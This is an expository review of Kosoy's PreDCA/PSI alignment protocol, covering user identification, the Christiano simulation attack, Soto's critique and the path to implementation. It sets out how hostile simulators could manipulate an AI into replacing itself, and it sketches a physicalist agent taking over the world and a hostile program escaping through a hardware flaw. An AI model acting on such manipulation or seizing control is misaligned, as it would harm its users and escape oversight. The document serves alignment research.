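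In each remaining hypothesis, the AI infers the utility functions of the human precursors and combines them. It must then combine the results across hypotheses. It could put them on a common scale and add them, or choose its policy by a vote in which each hypothesis counts in proportion to its prior weight. In the example, the AI rules out the simulated scene because Mallory is present. In the ordinary scene, it serves Alice, Bob and every other human who could have prevented its existence, including people who died long ago.

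### Finding the person at the terminal

Kosoy then added a way to narrow this down to the user. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the AI prints one of 32 symbols at random. Alice sees the symbol, so she gets all 5 bits. If the terminal beeps for half of the symbols and Bob hears it through the door, he gets 1 bit.

One can also measure how much Alice's actions affect what the AI observes. Together, the two measurements detect a causal loop, in which the AI's output affects an agent and the agent's response affects the AI. The loop through Alice takes a few seconds, while the loop through Bob might take an hour, if he comes in to complain about the beeping. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor whose loop takes the least time.

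The loop carries less information on the way back because the camera records Alice's face and hands but not every nerve signal in her brain. Kosoy therefore suggested setting a time by which only the user's loop should have closed and choosing the agent whose loop carries the most information by then.

All this requires a notion of causation between programs, which Kosoy gets by applying the bridge transform twice. The first application determines which programs the universe runs. The second determines which programs' outputs affect whether the universe runs a chosen group of programs. Receiving an input is a special case of this causation, because "Alice's program runs on the symbol 5" is itself a computation, and the universe runs it only if the AI prints a 5. The second application can be set up in two ways, and Kosoy wasn't sure which is correct.

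### The 2023 version

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and simplified it. For each hypothesis in the prior:

1. Find all the agents.
2. Identify the user, the agent in a short and tight causal loop with the AI during the AI's early history.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses one policy π for the whole prior, which maximizes

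Σ ζ(Θ) · E[U_Θ | π, Θ],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses that remain and U_Θ is the utility function of the user under Θ. If Θ leaves some things open, the expectation is the worst case.

The first step combines the bridge transform with ADAM to form an operator that turns a hypothesis into a list of agents. Without it, a designer would have to specify Alice's behavior and what counts as her actions. Nobody can observe what she would do in every situation she might have faced, and it isn't obvious whether her actions are the movements of her muscles or the signals that leave her brain. If engineers attached sensors to her muscles, the AI might also mistake the sensor readings for her actions. The operator would solve all of these problems, though Kosoy doesn't know how it would work in practice for humans.

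In the second step, any agent whose loop is tighter than some threshold counts as a user (Kosoy, 2022). The table shows what happens in variations on the scene.

| Hypothesis | Agents within the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is at the terminal and Bob is in the corridor | Alice | The AI counts Alice's utility |
| Mallory simulates this scene and only watches | Alice | The AI counts Alice's utility |
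| Mallory simulates it and alters the AI's inputs in response to its outputs | Alice, Mallory | The AI discards the hypothesis |
| Bob has joined Alice at the terminal | Alice, Bob | The AI discards the hypothesis |

The 2022 classifier would have eliminated both of Mallory's simulations. The new rule keeps the one in which he only watches, but the AI still has the right user in that hypothesis.

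The last row is more troubling because if Bob really has joined Alice, the AI discards the true hypothesis and plans with the false ones that remain. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that the designers must make sure the room contains no other agents and must set the threshold for agency correctly. Kosoy compares the danger to the film *The Fly*, in which a teleporter merges a scientist with a fly that got into the machine.

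Kosoy leaves the extension from one user to a group "as an exercise to the reader". She speculates in a footnote that the extension may be unnecessary, because the AI could bring about cooperation among all the agents who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. Until someone works out the extension, Bob's wishes count only as far as Alice cares about them, whereas the original PreDCA would have counted them directly.

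Kosoy dropped the classifier because she conjectured that an AI and a user in such close contact would come to similar beliefs, so the AI wouldn't accept a simulation hypothesis that the user had no reason to believe. Her reason for dropping the precursor test is less clear. In 2022, she had written that the AI would need the test even with the causal loop, because it could otherwise create a new agent and make that agent the nominal user. Presumably the restriction to the AI's early history now prevents this, since the AI hasn't yet had time to create an agent at that point.

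Kosoy's later review of progress since the 2023 statement lists no new version of the protocol. It mentions a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem, which she also considered the biggest issue with PSI. She calls Hanna Gabor's infra-Bayesian haggling the most promising direction for multi-agent systems. She doesn't connect haggling to the choice among several users, though that is one place where the protocol needs a theory of multi-agent systems.

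### The cut-off in the user's past

The AI serves Alice as she was before it began to influence her. If it served her future self, it could make its task easier by persuading her to want something simple. With the cut-off, it has nothing to gain from changing her, because it can't change what she wanted before then.

The restriction removes less information than one might expect, because an agent in this framework is a program, and a program determines a response to every possible input, including inputs it never received. The AI can therefore use Alice's entire policy, although it knows her only up to a certain day. Several programs may be equivalent descriptions of her, and Kosoy suggests that the simplest one should probably be chosen.

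Causation between programs also determines where the cut-off lies. Ordinarily, the cut-off is the moment Alice reads the AI's first output. But suppose she switched on the AI because she had correctly predicted how it would behave, which is the kind of case that made the precursor test work. The AI's policy then affected her before the AI existed, and it is unclear which part of her past is free of its influence.

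### Bargaining between possible users

Adding up the utilities of the users in different hypotheses can miss opportunities for trade. Suppose the camera image is too dark to show who is at the terminal, and the AI considers two hypotheses equally likely. In one, Alice is the user and Bob is in the corridor. In the other, the reverse is true. Alice cares most about animals, wherever they are, and Bob cares most about old buildings.

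An AI that follows the steps above waits until it knows who the user is, then does whatever that person wants most. Suppose this is worth 10 to the user and 0 to the other person. Before anyone knows which hypothesis is true, each person expects 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5. But the AI could instead choose an outcome worth 9 to the user and 4 to the other person, and each would then expect 0.5 · 9 + 0.5 · 4 = 6.5. Philosophers call such an exchange acausal trade when the parties can't communicate and each benefits only because the other would have done the same.

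To make such trades possible, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds two optional steps. In each hypothesis, the AI also infers the user's prior. It then performs Nash bargaining between all possible users, each of whom judges policies by their own prior and utility function. In Nash bargaining, the parties choose the option that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Here, if there is no agreement, the AI follows the policy it chose without bargaining.

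In the example, the compromise gives Alice and Bob a gain of 1.5 each, for a product of 2.25. A policy that Alice valued at 8 and Bob at 5.5 would give gains of 3 and 0.5, for a product of 1.5, so the AI would choose the compromise.

Kosoy doesn't specify whether improbable users should count for less. In standard Nash bargaining, everyone's gain counts equally, so a person who is the user only under a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion would have as much influence on the compromise as Alice. This could matter a great deal if that hypothesis were one of Mallory's.

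### An objective without an algorithm

The steps specify the function that the AI should maximize, but leave open how to do so. No computer could carry them out literally, because the prior contains infinitely many hypotheses and ADAM depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Kosoy points out that for some simple priors, such as those over small Markov decision processes, a feasible learning algorithm can come close to Bayes-optimal behavior without listing every hypothesis or calculating exact updates. She hopes that some feasible algorithm will approximate PSI in the same way. Its details are unknown, and she expects to begin describing them only after substantial progress on the theory of agents.

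### Soto's critique

Martín Soto wrote a summary and a critique of PreDCA in 2022 as part of an application to a training program for alignment researchers, and Kosoy replied in the comments. Soto thought PreDCA was probably the most serious attempt to make something like coherent extrapolated volition workable, the older idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But he had doubts about almost every step of the protocol.

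He began with the bridge transform, which is meant to find the programs that the universe runs but can also include others. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory, and another searches for a model of the theory, which would prove there is none. If exactly one of them will succeed, a computer that runs the first also reveals the output of the second. The transform then counts both as running, although the computer runs only the first.

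This would be alarming if it led the transform to find people who were never simulated. In Soto's example, a program simulates a room in which a person gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and the program outputs whether the person screams. Any computer that finds the contradiction also reveals this output, without simulating anybody. Kosoy replied that a person in a room produces many other outputs, such as words and movements, and the universe reveals none of these if all it contains is a search for contradictions. The transform therefore wouldn't find a person there. Soto accepted this. The reply protects the search for users, since a user's program has many outputs, but the original point still holds for programs whose only output is a single bit.

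Soto also objected to the monotonicity principle and to the framework's inability to count how often a computation occurs. He argued that even if the framework is right on these points, users have other intuitions, and the AI is supposed to serve the users. Ogren's later repair removes the principle, but the framework still cannot count how often a computation occurs.

The classifier seemed hopeless to him because a simulator could resemble a human as closely as necessary. When Kosoy answered that she no longer needed it, he asked whether Mallory could defeat the causal loop instead. Mallory might slow down the simulation, read the AI's output before the simulated Alice does, and respond through tiny changes in the simulated physics, which would make his loop tighter than hers. Kosoy replied that, because of the threshold, Alice and Mallory would both count as users and the AI would discard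 the hypothesis.

Soto wondered whether Mallory could also push Alice outside the threshold. Kosoy thought not, because the simulation must match everything the AI observes, including how quickly Alice replies. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe every detail of Alice's brain, so Mallory could delay some of the signals in it. Kosoy replied that a slight delay would still leave her within the threshold.

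She was more concerned about a simulation of Alice that is convincing on camera but too crude to count as an agent. Mallory might then be the only user, and the AI would serve him. Kosoy suggested that crude agents could also count as candidates, in which case there would again be two users. Alternatively, anything that imitates Alice well enough might itself be an agent with similar goals. Neither suggestion is precise yet.

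A reader of Soto's summary worried that the cut-off makes the AI reconstruct Alice's past from surviving traces, which somebody could destroy or fake. Soto answered that such tampering leaves traces of its own, and that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would probably be too weak to be dangerous. The second claim is doubtful, since an AI might understand the present very well and still be unable to recover a burned diary. But the protocol has some protection against lost evidence, because an AI that is unsure what Alice wanted considers several hypotheses about her utility function and chooses a policy that does well on average over them.

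Soto also feared that fixing the user's values at one moment would permanently shape the future. Those values include the biases and quirks of a particular civilization, and he doubted that the theory could always separate these biases and quirks from what people really care about. Kosoy didn't consider this a meaningful concern, because if the user wants later generations to make their own decisions, the user's utility function already includes that, and if not, nothing is lost according to the user's own values.

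This answers the worry only if the AI has inferred Alice's utility function correctly. Kosoy herself had listed as a weakness that once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If the AI has mistaken one of Alice's biases for a value, she may be unable to correct it.

Soto's main worry was that the AI must search an enormous space of hypotheses, and that somebody must keep the dangerous ones from influencing it. Since the hypotheses determine what the AI does, he suspected that making this search safe might be as hard as finding a safe AI among all possible programs. Kosoy replied that a large variety of attacks doesn't rule out a defense against all of them. Cryptographers can prove that such defenses are secure, and she hopes to turn her informal arguments into a similar theorem. The comparison is a good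 answer to an objection based only on the number of possible attacks. However, cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker is able to do, while PSI still lacks exact definitions of a user and a tight loop.

Another reader pointed out that all these filters apply to hypotheses, whereas a real AI would use shortcuts to update its beliefs. A process with its own goals might arise within those shortcuts, where no filter would find it. Soto agreed that he had overlooked this. Kosoy answered the same objection by saying that the AI would not use arbitrary shortcuts. It would run an algorithm that is proven, or at least conjectured with good support, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability, as some existing algorithms do for small Markov decision processes. The reader complained that PreDCA then assumes someone will later supply an ideal theory of learning. That fairly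 describes the protocol's dependence on the rest of the agenda, which does not yet include such a theory.

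## The argument that the protocol would be safe

A proof that PSI is safe needs an exact definition of alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes that an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. If the user has the utility function U and the prior ζ_user, the AI's policy π should come close to maximizing

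Σ ζ_user(Θ) · E[U | π, Θ],

where the sum runs over the hypotheses Θ. PSI maximizes something slightly different:

Σ ζ(Θ) · E[U_Θ | π, Θ].

Here ζ is the AI's prior, and U_Θ is the utility function that the AI infers for whoever is the user under Θ. Kosoy therefore has to show that it makes little difference to replace U with U_Θ, which she calls axiological alignment, and ζ_user with ζ, which she calls epistemic alignment.

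### Why the user's beliefs count

One might prefer an AI whose beliefs are more accurate than the user's. Kosoy answers that the criterion describes the AI a rational person would choose to run, and that people can only choose by their own beliefs. The AI can still do better than the user by gathering more evidence.

Suppose Alice has an illness that she thinks is type A with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4, and each type needs a different drug. If she has to choose now, she takes the drug for A and expects it to work with probability 0.6. An AI with the same beliefs might first run a test that is right 95 percent of the time, and Alice would then expect it to cure her with probability 0.95. Another AI is nearly certain, without any evidence, that the illness is type B. Alice expects that AI to cure her with probability of only about 0.4, so she has no reason to choose it,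 even if it happens to be right.

The criterion therefore doesn't ensure a good outcome. If Alice gives a true hypothesis no weight, an AI that ignores it too still counts as aligned.

Axiological alignment is roughly what other researchers call outer alignment, which means giving the AI the right goal. Epistemic alignment is supposed to imply inner alignment, the absence of harmful agents that form inside an AI as it learns. Kosoy reasons that a learner ends up accepting one of its hypotheses. If the AI's initial beliefs are very different from the user's, it may accept a hypothesis the user would have rejected, and a hostile agent within that hypothesis may then influence what the AI does.

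### What kind of agent the user is

Axiological alignment depends mainly on whether ADAM can find the user's goal. Kosoy must also decide whether to model the user as a physicalist agent or a Cartesian one, and she sees three possibilities.

If the user is a physicalist agent, the AI can be one too and adopt the user's utility function directly. In 2023 this required the monotonicity principle, which doesn't allow an agent to want a computation not to run. Kosoy would have had to explain why people would accept this restriction after enough reflection. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by using a new bridge transform. But Kosoy thinks an agent that can learn that the universe runs a program still can't confidently learn that it doesn't. An AI could therefore share Alice's wish that nobody suffer, but it could never be sure the wish had been fulfilled.

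It is also doubtful that people are physicalists. Kosoy points out that humanity struggled to accept having no special place in the universe, and that free will and quantum physics still confuse people in ways they shouldn't confuse a physicalist agent.

If the user is a Cartesian agent, the AI could be what Kosoy calls a transcartesian agent, which gives the privileged place in the universe to the user instead of itself. In her sketch, every hypothesis includes a rule for reading the user's actions and observations off the physical state, and the actions must match the output of the user's program. The AI's losses can depend on this history without obeying the monotonicity principle. However, the theory is at a very early stage, and it brings back bridge rules for the user. The AI might therefore believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would consider unlikely. Kosoy doesn't regard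 this as misalignment, because the user would find the same hypothesis convincing. This follows from the criterion, but it is hard to accept, because an AI that obeyed a hostile simulator would count as aligned if the user's own beliefs also favored obeying.

The remaining possibility is a physicalist AI with a Cartesian user. Someone would have to translate the user's utility function into one that refers to computations. Under the original bridge transform, the AI would ignore any negative value the user places on running a computation, so it wouldn't really share the user's values. Kosoy thinks this might not matter much, since the AI would have no strong incentive to run those computations. The new transform may avoid the problem, but Ogren doesn't work out the translation. This option also makes epistemic alignment harder to prove, because Kosoy's main conjecture about beliefs applies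 only when both agents are physicalists.

### The simulation attack

The main threat to epistemic alignment comes from an argument by Paul Christiano. Kosoy explained it to Daniel Filan in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, and said that it sounds absurd but becomes more convincing the more one thinks about it.

1. An AI with a simplicity prior and a Cartesian standpoint looks for the shortest explanation of its inputs. The ordinary explanation consists of the laws of physics and a long bridge rule that picks out this AI's camera from everything else in the universe.
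2. The prior also includes other universes with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. A program for such a universe only has to contain the laws, because the beings result from them.
3. Some of these beings want to influence our universe and work out that people here will build a powerful AI. They simulate what the AI would see and record it somewhere easy to describe, such as in the spins of certain electrons.
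4. The bridge rule for reading those spins is much shorter than the one for the camera. If the whole explanation is 100 bits shorter, its weight is 2^100 times as high, and the AI is practically certain that it is in the simulation.

The beings now control what the AI expects. If they make a false prediction, the AI can discover that their simulation isn't the real world, so they predict everything correctly until a decisive moment. They then make the AI expect something horrible to happen unless it replaces itself with a program of their choice. By the time the AI could find out that the prediction was false, it has already replaced itself. The beings could also make the AI expect a disaster if it ever deviates from a certain policy, so that it never deviates and never tests the prediction. An AI that only makes forecasts is also vulnerable, because the beings could make it give an answer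 with irreversible consequences.

A reader of Soto's summary of the protocol objected that no safety proposal could survive an adversary who was simulating us. Soto replied that the attack works if the AI believes it is in a simulation, even if we are not in one.

The strength of the argument depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down. It also assumes a prior that doesn't penalize long running times. Such a penalty would count against a hypothesis with an extra universe, but also against ordinary physics. Kosoy adds that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism by themselves. For example, a metacognitive agent might be able to run short versions of its own program and use them to state a physicalist hypothesis. This would weaken the attack, but she would still prefer an agent that starts out physicalist.

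### The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture

Kosoy describes the attack as a failure of agreement, in which the AI and its user have seen the same evidence from different places but only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation. Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976 seems to rule this out, but it assumes a common prior. It states that two Bayesian agents with a common prior can't have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event (Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada et al., *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, 2023). Common knowledge means that both agents know something, both know that they both know it, and so on. Cartesian agents don't really have a common prior, even if their priors look identical on paper, because each agent's prior is about its own actions and observations.

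The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and mostly the same evidence, will reach similar beliefs. To see why this might be true, suppose Alice is a head of government and Bob is her driver. Many simulators would have a reason to simulate what Alice sees, but hardly any would have a reason to simulate what Bob sees.

If Alice and Bob are Cartesian agents, they disagree about how likely a simulation made for Alice is. The simulation is a short explanation of Alice's observations, so she gives it a high probability. It is not a short explanation of Bob's observations, because they aren't recorded anywhere easy to find. If Bob believes in a simulation, it will probably be a different one, run by someone with a reason to simulate him.

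If they are physicalists, the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that universe A contains simulators who simulate Alice's viewpoint.
2. Alice sees Bob every day and would notice if he behaved strangely, so the simulators have to simulate Bob as well.
3. A physicalist agent exists wherever the universe runs its program. Bob therefore expects that, if universe A is real, he will have the experiences of the simulated Bob.
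4. Universe A thus accounts for Bob's experiences as well as for Alice's, and neither of them needs a bridge rule. If their priors are similar, they give universe A a similar probability.

Alice and Bob may both be wrong about universe A, but the criterion only requires them to agree. In PSI, the AI corresponds to Alice, because it is the one worth attacking, and the user corresponds to Bob. If the conjecture is true, any simulation the AI believes in also contains the user, in a tight causal loop with the AI, and the user has just as much reason to believe in it. The AI then still serves the right person and acts on beliefs that person would endorse.

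Aumann's result is the only theorem in the safety argument, and it doesn't cover physicalist agents. The simulation attack argument and the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture are both informal, and Kosoy only roughly outlines how one might prove that PSI satisfies the criterion. The conjecture isn't yet precise enough to prove or refute. It doesn't specify how similar the priors must be or how much evidence the agents must share. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also has no update rule, so an agent's beliefs after seeing evidence are defined only loosely, by how it behaves.

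### Where the conjecture could fail

Kosoy expects the user's prior to differ from the AI's about as much as the Solomonoff priors of two universal machines differ. If translating between the machines takes 100 bits, a hypothesis can have up to 2^100 times as much weight in one prior as in the other, which is as large as the simulation hypothesis's advantage in the attack. Evidence eventually removes most such differences. But the simulators show the AI exactly what it would see in the ordinary world until the decisive moment, so no evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses in time.

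Kosoy acknowledges that differences between the priors matter if the world contains traps, and the attack ends in a trap. She thinks the differences may not matter "critically", and suggests that PSI could rely more on the user's prior, as inferred by the AI. The AI would then have to separate the user's prior from the user's goals, which it can't do from the user's choices alone.

Traps also raise doubts about whether the agents' beliefs will converge. Kosoy has written elsewhere that, because of traps, physicalist agents can't in general learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true. Her proposed definition of learning for these agents covers only facts about computable mathematics. Physicalist agents also lack regret bounds, which Ogren considers critical to any proof that an agent is safe and aligned.

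The requirement of shared evidence is also awkward, because the AI is useful largely for finding out things the user doesn't know, and the more it finds out, the less of its evidence the user shares. Kosoy could reply that the criterion concerns the user's prior, so the right comparison is with what the user would believe after seeing everything the AI has seen. But a person who had seen all that would no longer be in the user's situation, and the conjecture concerns two agents who actually observe each other.

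In the 2022 version of the conjecture, Kosoy wondered whether the agents might also need similar utility functions. If so, the argument could be circular, because the AI would have to share the user's goals before the theorem could ensure that it did. She hoped the circularity might be harmless, as it is in some problems about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. The 2023 version omits this condition, but without a proof, nobody can be sure it is unnecessary.

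The second step of the argument about Alice and Bob is the weakest. If a crude puppet of Bob is enough to fool Alice, universe A doesn't run Bob's program. Bob then doesn't expect to find himself there, so Alice may believe in universe A while Bob does not. Kosoy doubts that a crude simulation would be enough, since the AI must be unable to distinguish it from the real user. If it is enough, counting crude simulations as agents would help the AI identify a user in universe A, but wouldn't make the real user believe in universe A. The simulators could still influence an AI that was trying to protect the puppet by threatening to harm it.

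### Inner alignment and approximate search

Kosoy believes that PSI alone "has a story for robust inner alignment", and she is surer of this if a protocol must also come with a plan to formalize the story. She adds that it doesn't limit the AI's abilities much. The AI pursues goals in the world directly, so people don't have to understand its plans, and there are no restrictions on its knowledge, its methods or the size of its impact. (She allows that the precautions against traps and side effects might make it less capable.)

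Other protocols also need an answer to the simulation attack, including those that only use AI to make predictions. But the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture isn't a complete answer to the problem of inner alignment, even in Kosoy's own terms. One of her examples of a harmful hypothesis, which doesn't involve simulators, is that running a program never has side effects. A metacognitive AI that was certain of this might simulate a hostile agent that escapes through a flaw in the hardware. Kosoy hopes to choose a prior under which the AI considers most programs harmless but not all, so that it is neither reckless nor too cautious to compute anything. More secure hardware would make such a prior easier to find. Yet her definition of learning for physicalist agents ignores side effects, because an agent that took them into account usually couldn't experiment as freely as learning requires.

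The conjecture also concerns only the AI's hypotheses. Soto worried about harmful agents in the shortcuts a practical AI uses to update them. A brute-force search through every hypothesis would be too simple to contain an agent. An agent in the shortcuts might, for example, favor a hypothesis that describes the user almost perfectly, except for one small mistake that changes what the AI does.

Kosoy's reply relies on a learning algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis. She also hopes for an agreement theorem that excludes harmful hypotheses completely, and Soto was satisfied with this. But even a proof of convergence might not be enough, because the algorithm could do irreversible harm before it finds the correct hypothesis.

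The reply also assumes that the AI learns its hypotheses and plans with them in separate processes. Kosoy suspects that planning can't create harmful agents, because it doesn't involve learning. She concedes that modern deep reinforcement learning systems may not separate the two, and says that their learned estimates of future reward should then count as part of the hypothesis. It isn't clear how the argument about Alice and Bob would apply to such a hypothesis, since an estimate of future reward doesn't describe a universe that could contain either of them.

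### Why the protocol does not aim at corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, even when its goals give it a reason to resist. PSI isn't designed to make an AI corrigible. Kosoy considers corrigibility a rather unnatural concept, which makes it hard to define and therefore hard to build, and she is pessimistic about approaches that depend on it. She thinks weaker versions might be feasible, such as her Hippocratic principle, which is meant to keep an AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance.

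She has also argued that physicalism makes some other safety measures much more dangerous. Designers might try to prevent an AI from making long-term plans by having it care only about the near future. For a Cartesian agent, this means caring mostly about the first part of its history. A physicalist agent with the same goal cares about what happens wherever the universe runs its program on short histories, no matter when. It might therefore take over the world, however long that takes, and then run its program on the short histories it likes best.

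Kosoy takes this as some evidence that more capable agents tend to be less corrigible. For PSI, she suggests that good interpretability tools would let people examine what the AI has inferred, and so reduce the danger that it acts on a mistaken idea of the user's values.

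## From the theory to an AI system that could be built

Implementing PSI's objective first requires a prior that a computer can use. Limiting the running time of the programs in the Solomonoff prior, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does, typically yields an agent that is computable but still far too slow to use. There are efficient algorithms for Markov decision processes with few states, but priors over these processes usually don't favor simple hypotheses, and processes this small can't describe anything as complicated as a busy street.

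*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for a "frugal" prior with four properties.

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
2. It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a computer can find a nearly optimal policy in a time polynomial in the lengths of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn the true hypothesis with a good regret bound.

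The third property is very demanding, because planning in a world can be much harder than simulating it. Suppose a room has 100 switches and a lamp that lights only if the switches meet several hundred conditions, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 17 is down, or switch 40 is up". A short program can simulate the room by checking each condition. But to turn on the lamp, an agent has to find a setting that meets all the conditions. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, a language with the third property can't have short descriptions for all such rooms.

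So the prior can't be rich enough to include every world that is easy to simulate. Infra-Bayesian laws might help, because a law could describe everything in the room except which settings light the lamp. The law would be true, and a computer might plan with it easily, but the agent could no longer count on turning on the lamp. Kosoy acknowledges that the frugal prior may have to be a prior over laws, and PSI would need a version for physicalist hypotheses. The fourth property raises a separate difficulty. If only one setting lights the lamp, the room is a password game, so a good regret bound would have to treat the setting as noise.

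### Three candidate languages

The 100 switches have 2^100 settings, or about 10^30, so no agent could store a table of what happens in each. An agent instead needs a language that builds a description of the world out of descriptions of its parts. AIXI's language consists of all programs, which may run for any length of time or never halt. Kosoy suspects that imposing a time limit works badly because the limit is unrelated to how programs are composed. She has three starting points for a better language and thinks it may combine several of them.

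**Compositional polytope-MDPs** have two operations. The first combines parts that don't interact. Ten bakeries with 100 states each have 100^10, or 10^20, joint states, but describing each bakery separately requires listing only 1,000 states in total. If the total reward is a weighted sum of the bakeries' rewards, the agent can plan for each bakery separately.

The second operation connects a fast process to a slow one. Suppose a baker decides every hour whether to work at the oven or the counter. The bakery's reputation changes over months and depends on the share of hours spent at the oven. The agent can plan as follows.

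1. It works out which shares are possible. Because the oven needs cleaning, this might be anything up to 80 percent.
2. It treats the share as a single action in the slow process, and chooses the best share for each state of the reputation.
3. It finds an hourly schedule that produces the chosen share.

If the best share is 60 percent, spending 60 percent of the hours at the oven is an instrumental goal, a goal the agent has only because it serves another goal. Kosoy considers this a natural way to formalize such goals. The agent can find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, so the language has the third property.

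It is far from having the second. In a real town, a customer who leaves one bakery walks into the next, which the first operation does not allow. Kosoy lists more operations, an infra-Bayesian version, and regret bounds as remaining work. In a review written around the end of 2024, she mentioned an unpublished draft by researchers she had mentored at MATS, a training program in alignment research, and said she hoped they would finish it in 2025. As of May 2026, the topic page *Infra-Bayesianism* listed no article on the language, though one could have been published without that tag.

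**String machines** are networks of automata. Kosoy (2023) introduced them in *Compositional language for hypotheses about computations* to describe beliefs about the outputs of programs, which metacognitive and physicalist agents both need. In one of her examples, a string machine uses far fewer states than a single automaton to check whether a string of zeros and ones repeats with a period of 20. The single automaton must store the last 20 digits, which takes more than a million states. The string machine instead chains together 20 small automata. The first checks that digits 1, 21, 41 and so on are equal, the second does the same for digits 2, 22, 42 and so on, and each passes the string along only if its digits agree. Each automaton needs about 60 states to track its position in the cycle and store one digit, so the chain needs about 1,200.

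A string machine can also build another machine and run it. To check whether two strings are equal, it can turn the first into a chain of automata and feed the second through the chain. For the string 011, the chain removes a 0, then a 1, then another 1, and then checks that nothing is left. Without the ability to build machines, the language can't compare two strings. But if machines can build machines without limit, the language can express any program, and all the old problems return. Kosoy therefore limits how many levels of machines can build one another.

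That isn't enough to keep the language tractable. An automaton that doubles its output for each symbol it reads can turn 30 symbols into about a billion. If a second such automaton reads that output, it doubles its own output about a billion times. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, address this by giving every object a size and limiting how much each step can add to it. They prove conditions under which string machines, including some that build other machines, run in polynomial time.

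Their theorems concern running the machines, but an agent would also have to plan with them and learn which one is correct. The theorems also cover only deterministic machines, whereas hypotheses need probabilities. If two programs contain the same subroutine, an agent that is unsure of the subroutine's output should be unsure in the same way in both programs. Kosoy's sketch of a probabilistic version achieves this by having all the automata read from one shared tape of random bits. David Jaz Myers pointed out an error in one section of the sketch. Kosoy thinks it is probably repairable, but noted that she had no working construction for that part.

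**Infra-Bayesian logic** combines logic with probability. In ordinary logic, the statement "the lamp is red or green" picks out a set of colors. In infra-Bayesian logic, it would pick out a credal set, here all the distributions that give every other color zero probability. A second statement might require that red have a probability of at least 0.3. Joining the two with "and" keeps only the distributions that satisfy both. Such statements are a natural way to write laws for worlds that the agent sees only in part.

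The version Kosoy prefers can also make statements about predicates, but technical difficulties have kept her from fully defining what its statements mean. A simpler version is fully defined but seems less suitable for describing an agent's environment. There are hints that the simplest version, which only joins whole statements with words such as "and" and "or", may be easier to compute with than its classical counterpart. Kosoy says this is still unclear, and it would be remarkable because the classical version includes the satisfiability problem.

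In the same review, she called the search for a frugal language "very much open". She expected some help from her work on ambiguous online learning and from categorical systems theory, a branch of mathematics about how systems combine. In 2026, she and Pathak published an efficient algorithm for robust bandits, which shows that a computer can sometimes learn and plan with infra-Bayesian hypotheses. But those hypotheses are linear equations about a single repeated choice, and simpler ones aren't favored, so they don't amount to a frugal prior.

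### The four-step plan

A frugal prior would be part of the first step in Kosoy's plan for getting from the present theory to a working AI.

1. Develop the theory of agents until there are fairly good solutions to the five problems, and to any others that turn up.
2. Make PSI precise, first as an informal model, then as a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and finally as a model realistic enough that somebody could conceivably build it.
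3. Answer the questions outside theoretical computer science on which the design or the proof of alignment depends.
4. Build the AI.

The steps overlap, but Kosoy gives most of the second step a lower priority until the first is much further along. In 2023 she placed PSI in the informal phase of the second step, meaning that its model draws on mathematical ideas but isn't rigorous. In her later review, she reports progress on the first step but no toy model of PSI.

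The first model in the toy phase might require only that the AI be computable, or not even that. A later one could run in time polynomial in the number of states a hypothesis has, and the last would have to run in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description. For the room with 100 switches, a hypothesis has about 10^30 states but can be described in a page of conditions. The realistic phase begins with a model that people could implement if all research on AI capabilities stopped and they had a hundred years to get the AI running.

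The fourth step could take several forms. At one extreme, engineers would implement an algorithm with proven guarantees and formally verify that the code satisfies them. At the other, they would build something only loosely based on the model and use the theory to argue that the differences don't matter. The second approach would lose much of the reassurance of a proof, because the argument about the differences would be the sort of informal reasoning that the program was meant to replace.

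### What the plan takes from elsewhere

A proof of alignment is only as reliable as its assumptions, and Kosoy says that physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology might have to supply or check them. Some of these inputs are easy to identify from the rest of the agenda.

- Cognitive science would have to establish whether people are enough like the agents in the theory, and whether to model them as physicalist or Cartesian.
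- Brain science would help decide what counts as a person's inputs and outputs, and whether inner speech is among them.
- Physics and computer engineering would have to determine when running a program can have side effects, and how to build hardware that prevents them.
- The people who install the AI would have to make sure that the room contains one user and no other agents.

A theory that depends on all this can be self-contained only in a limited sense. Structural engineering theory doesn't contain the strength of a particular steel beam, but it specifies which strength to measure and what follows from the result. PSI could be self-contained in the same way if it listed every fact it needs and required no further ideas about alignment.

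The list can't be completed yet because the definitions needed to derive it are missing. Some of the facts may also be hard for any outside science to establish. For example, the argument for epistemic alignment assumes that the user's prior resembles the AI's. Psychologists can test particular beliefs, such as whether people overestimate the risk of flying, but nobody knows how to measure the distance in bits between a person's prior and a particular machine's. If the final theorem has a condition of this kind, step three will involve more than looking up facts.

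### Whether neural networks already have such a prior

Kosoy thinks it plausible that the algorithms that train large neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models, already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. Cataltepe and Kosoy make the related point that a network approximating an agent whose hypotheses are automata must exploit some structure that saves space, because it couldn't keep track of exponentially many states.

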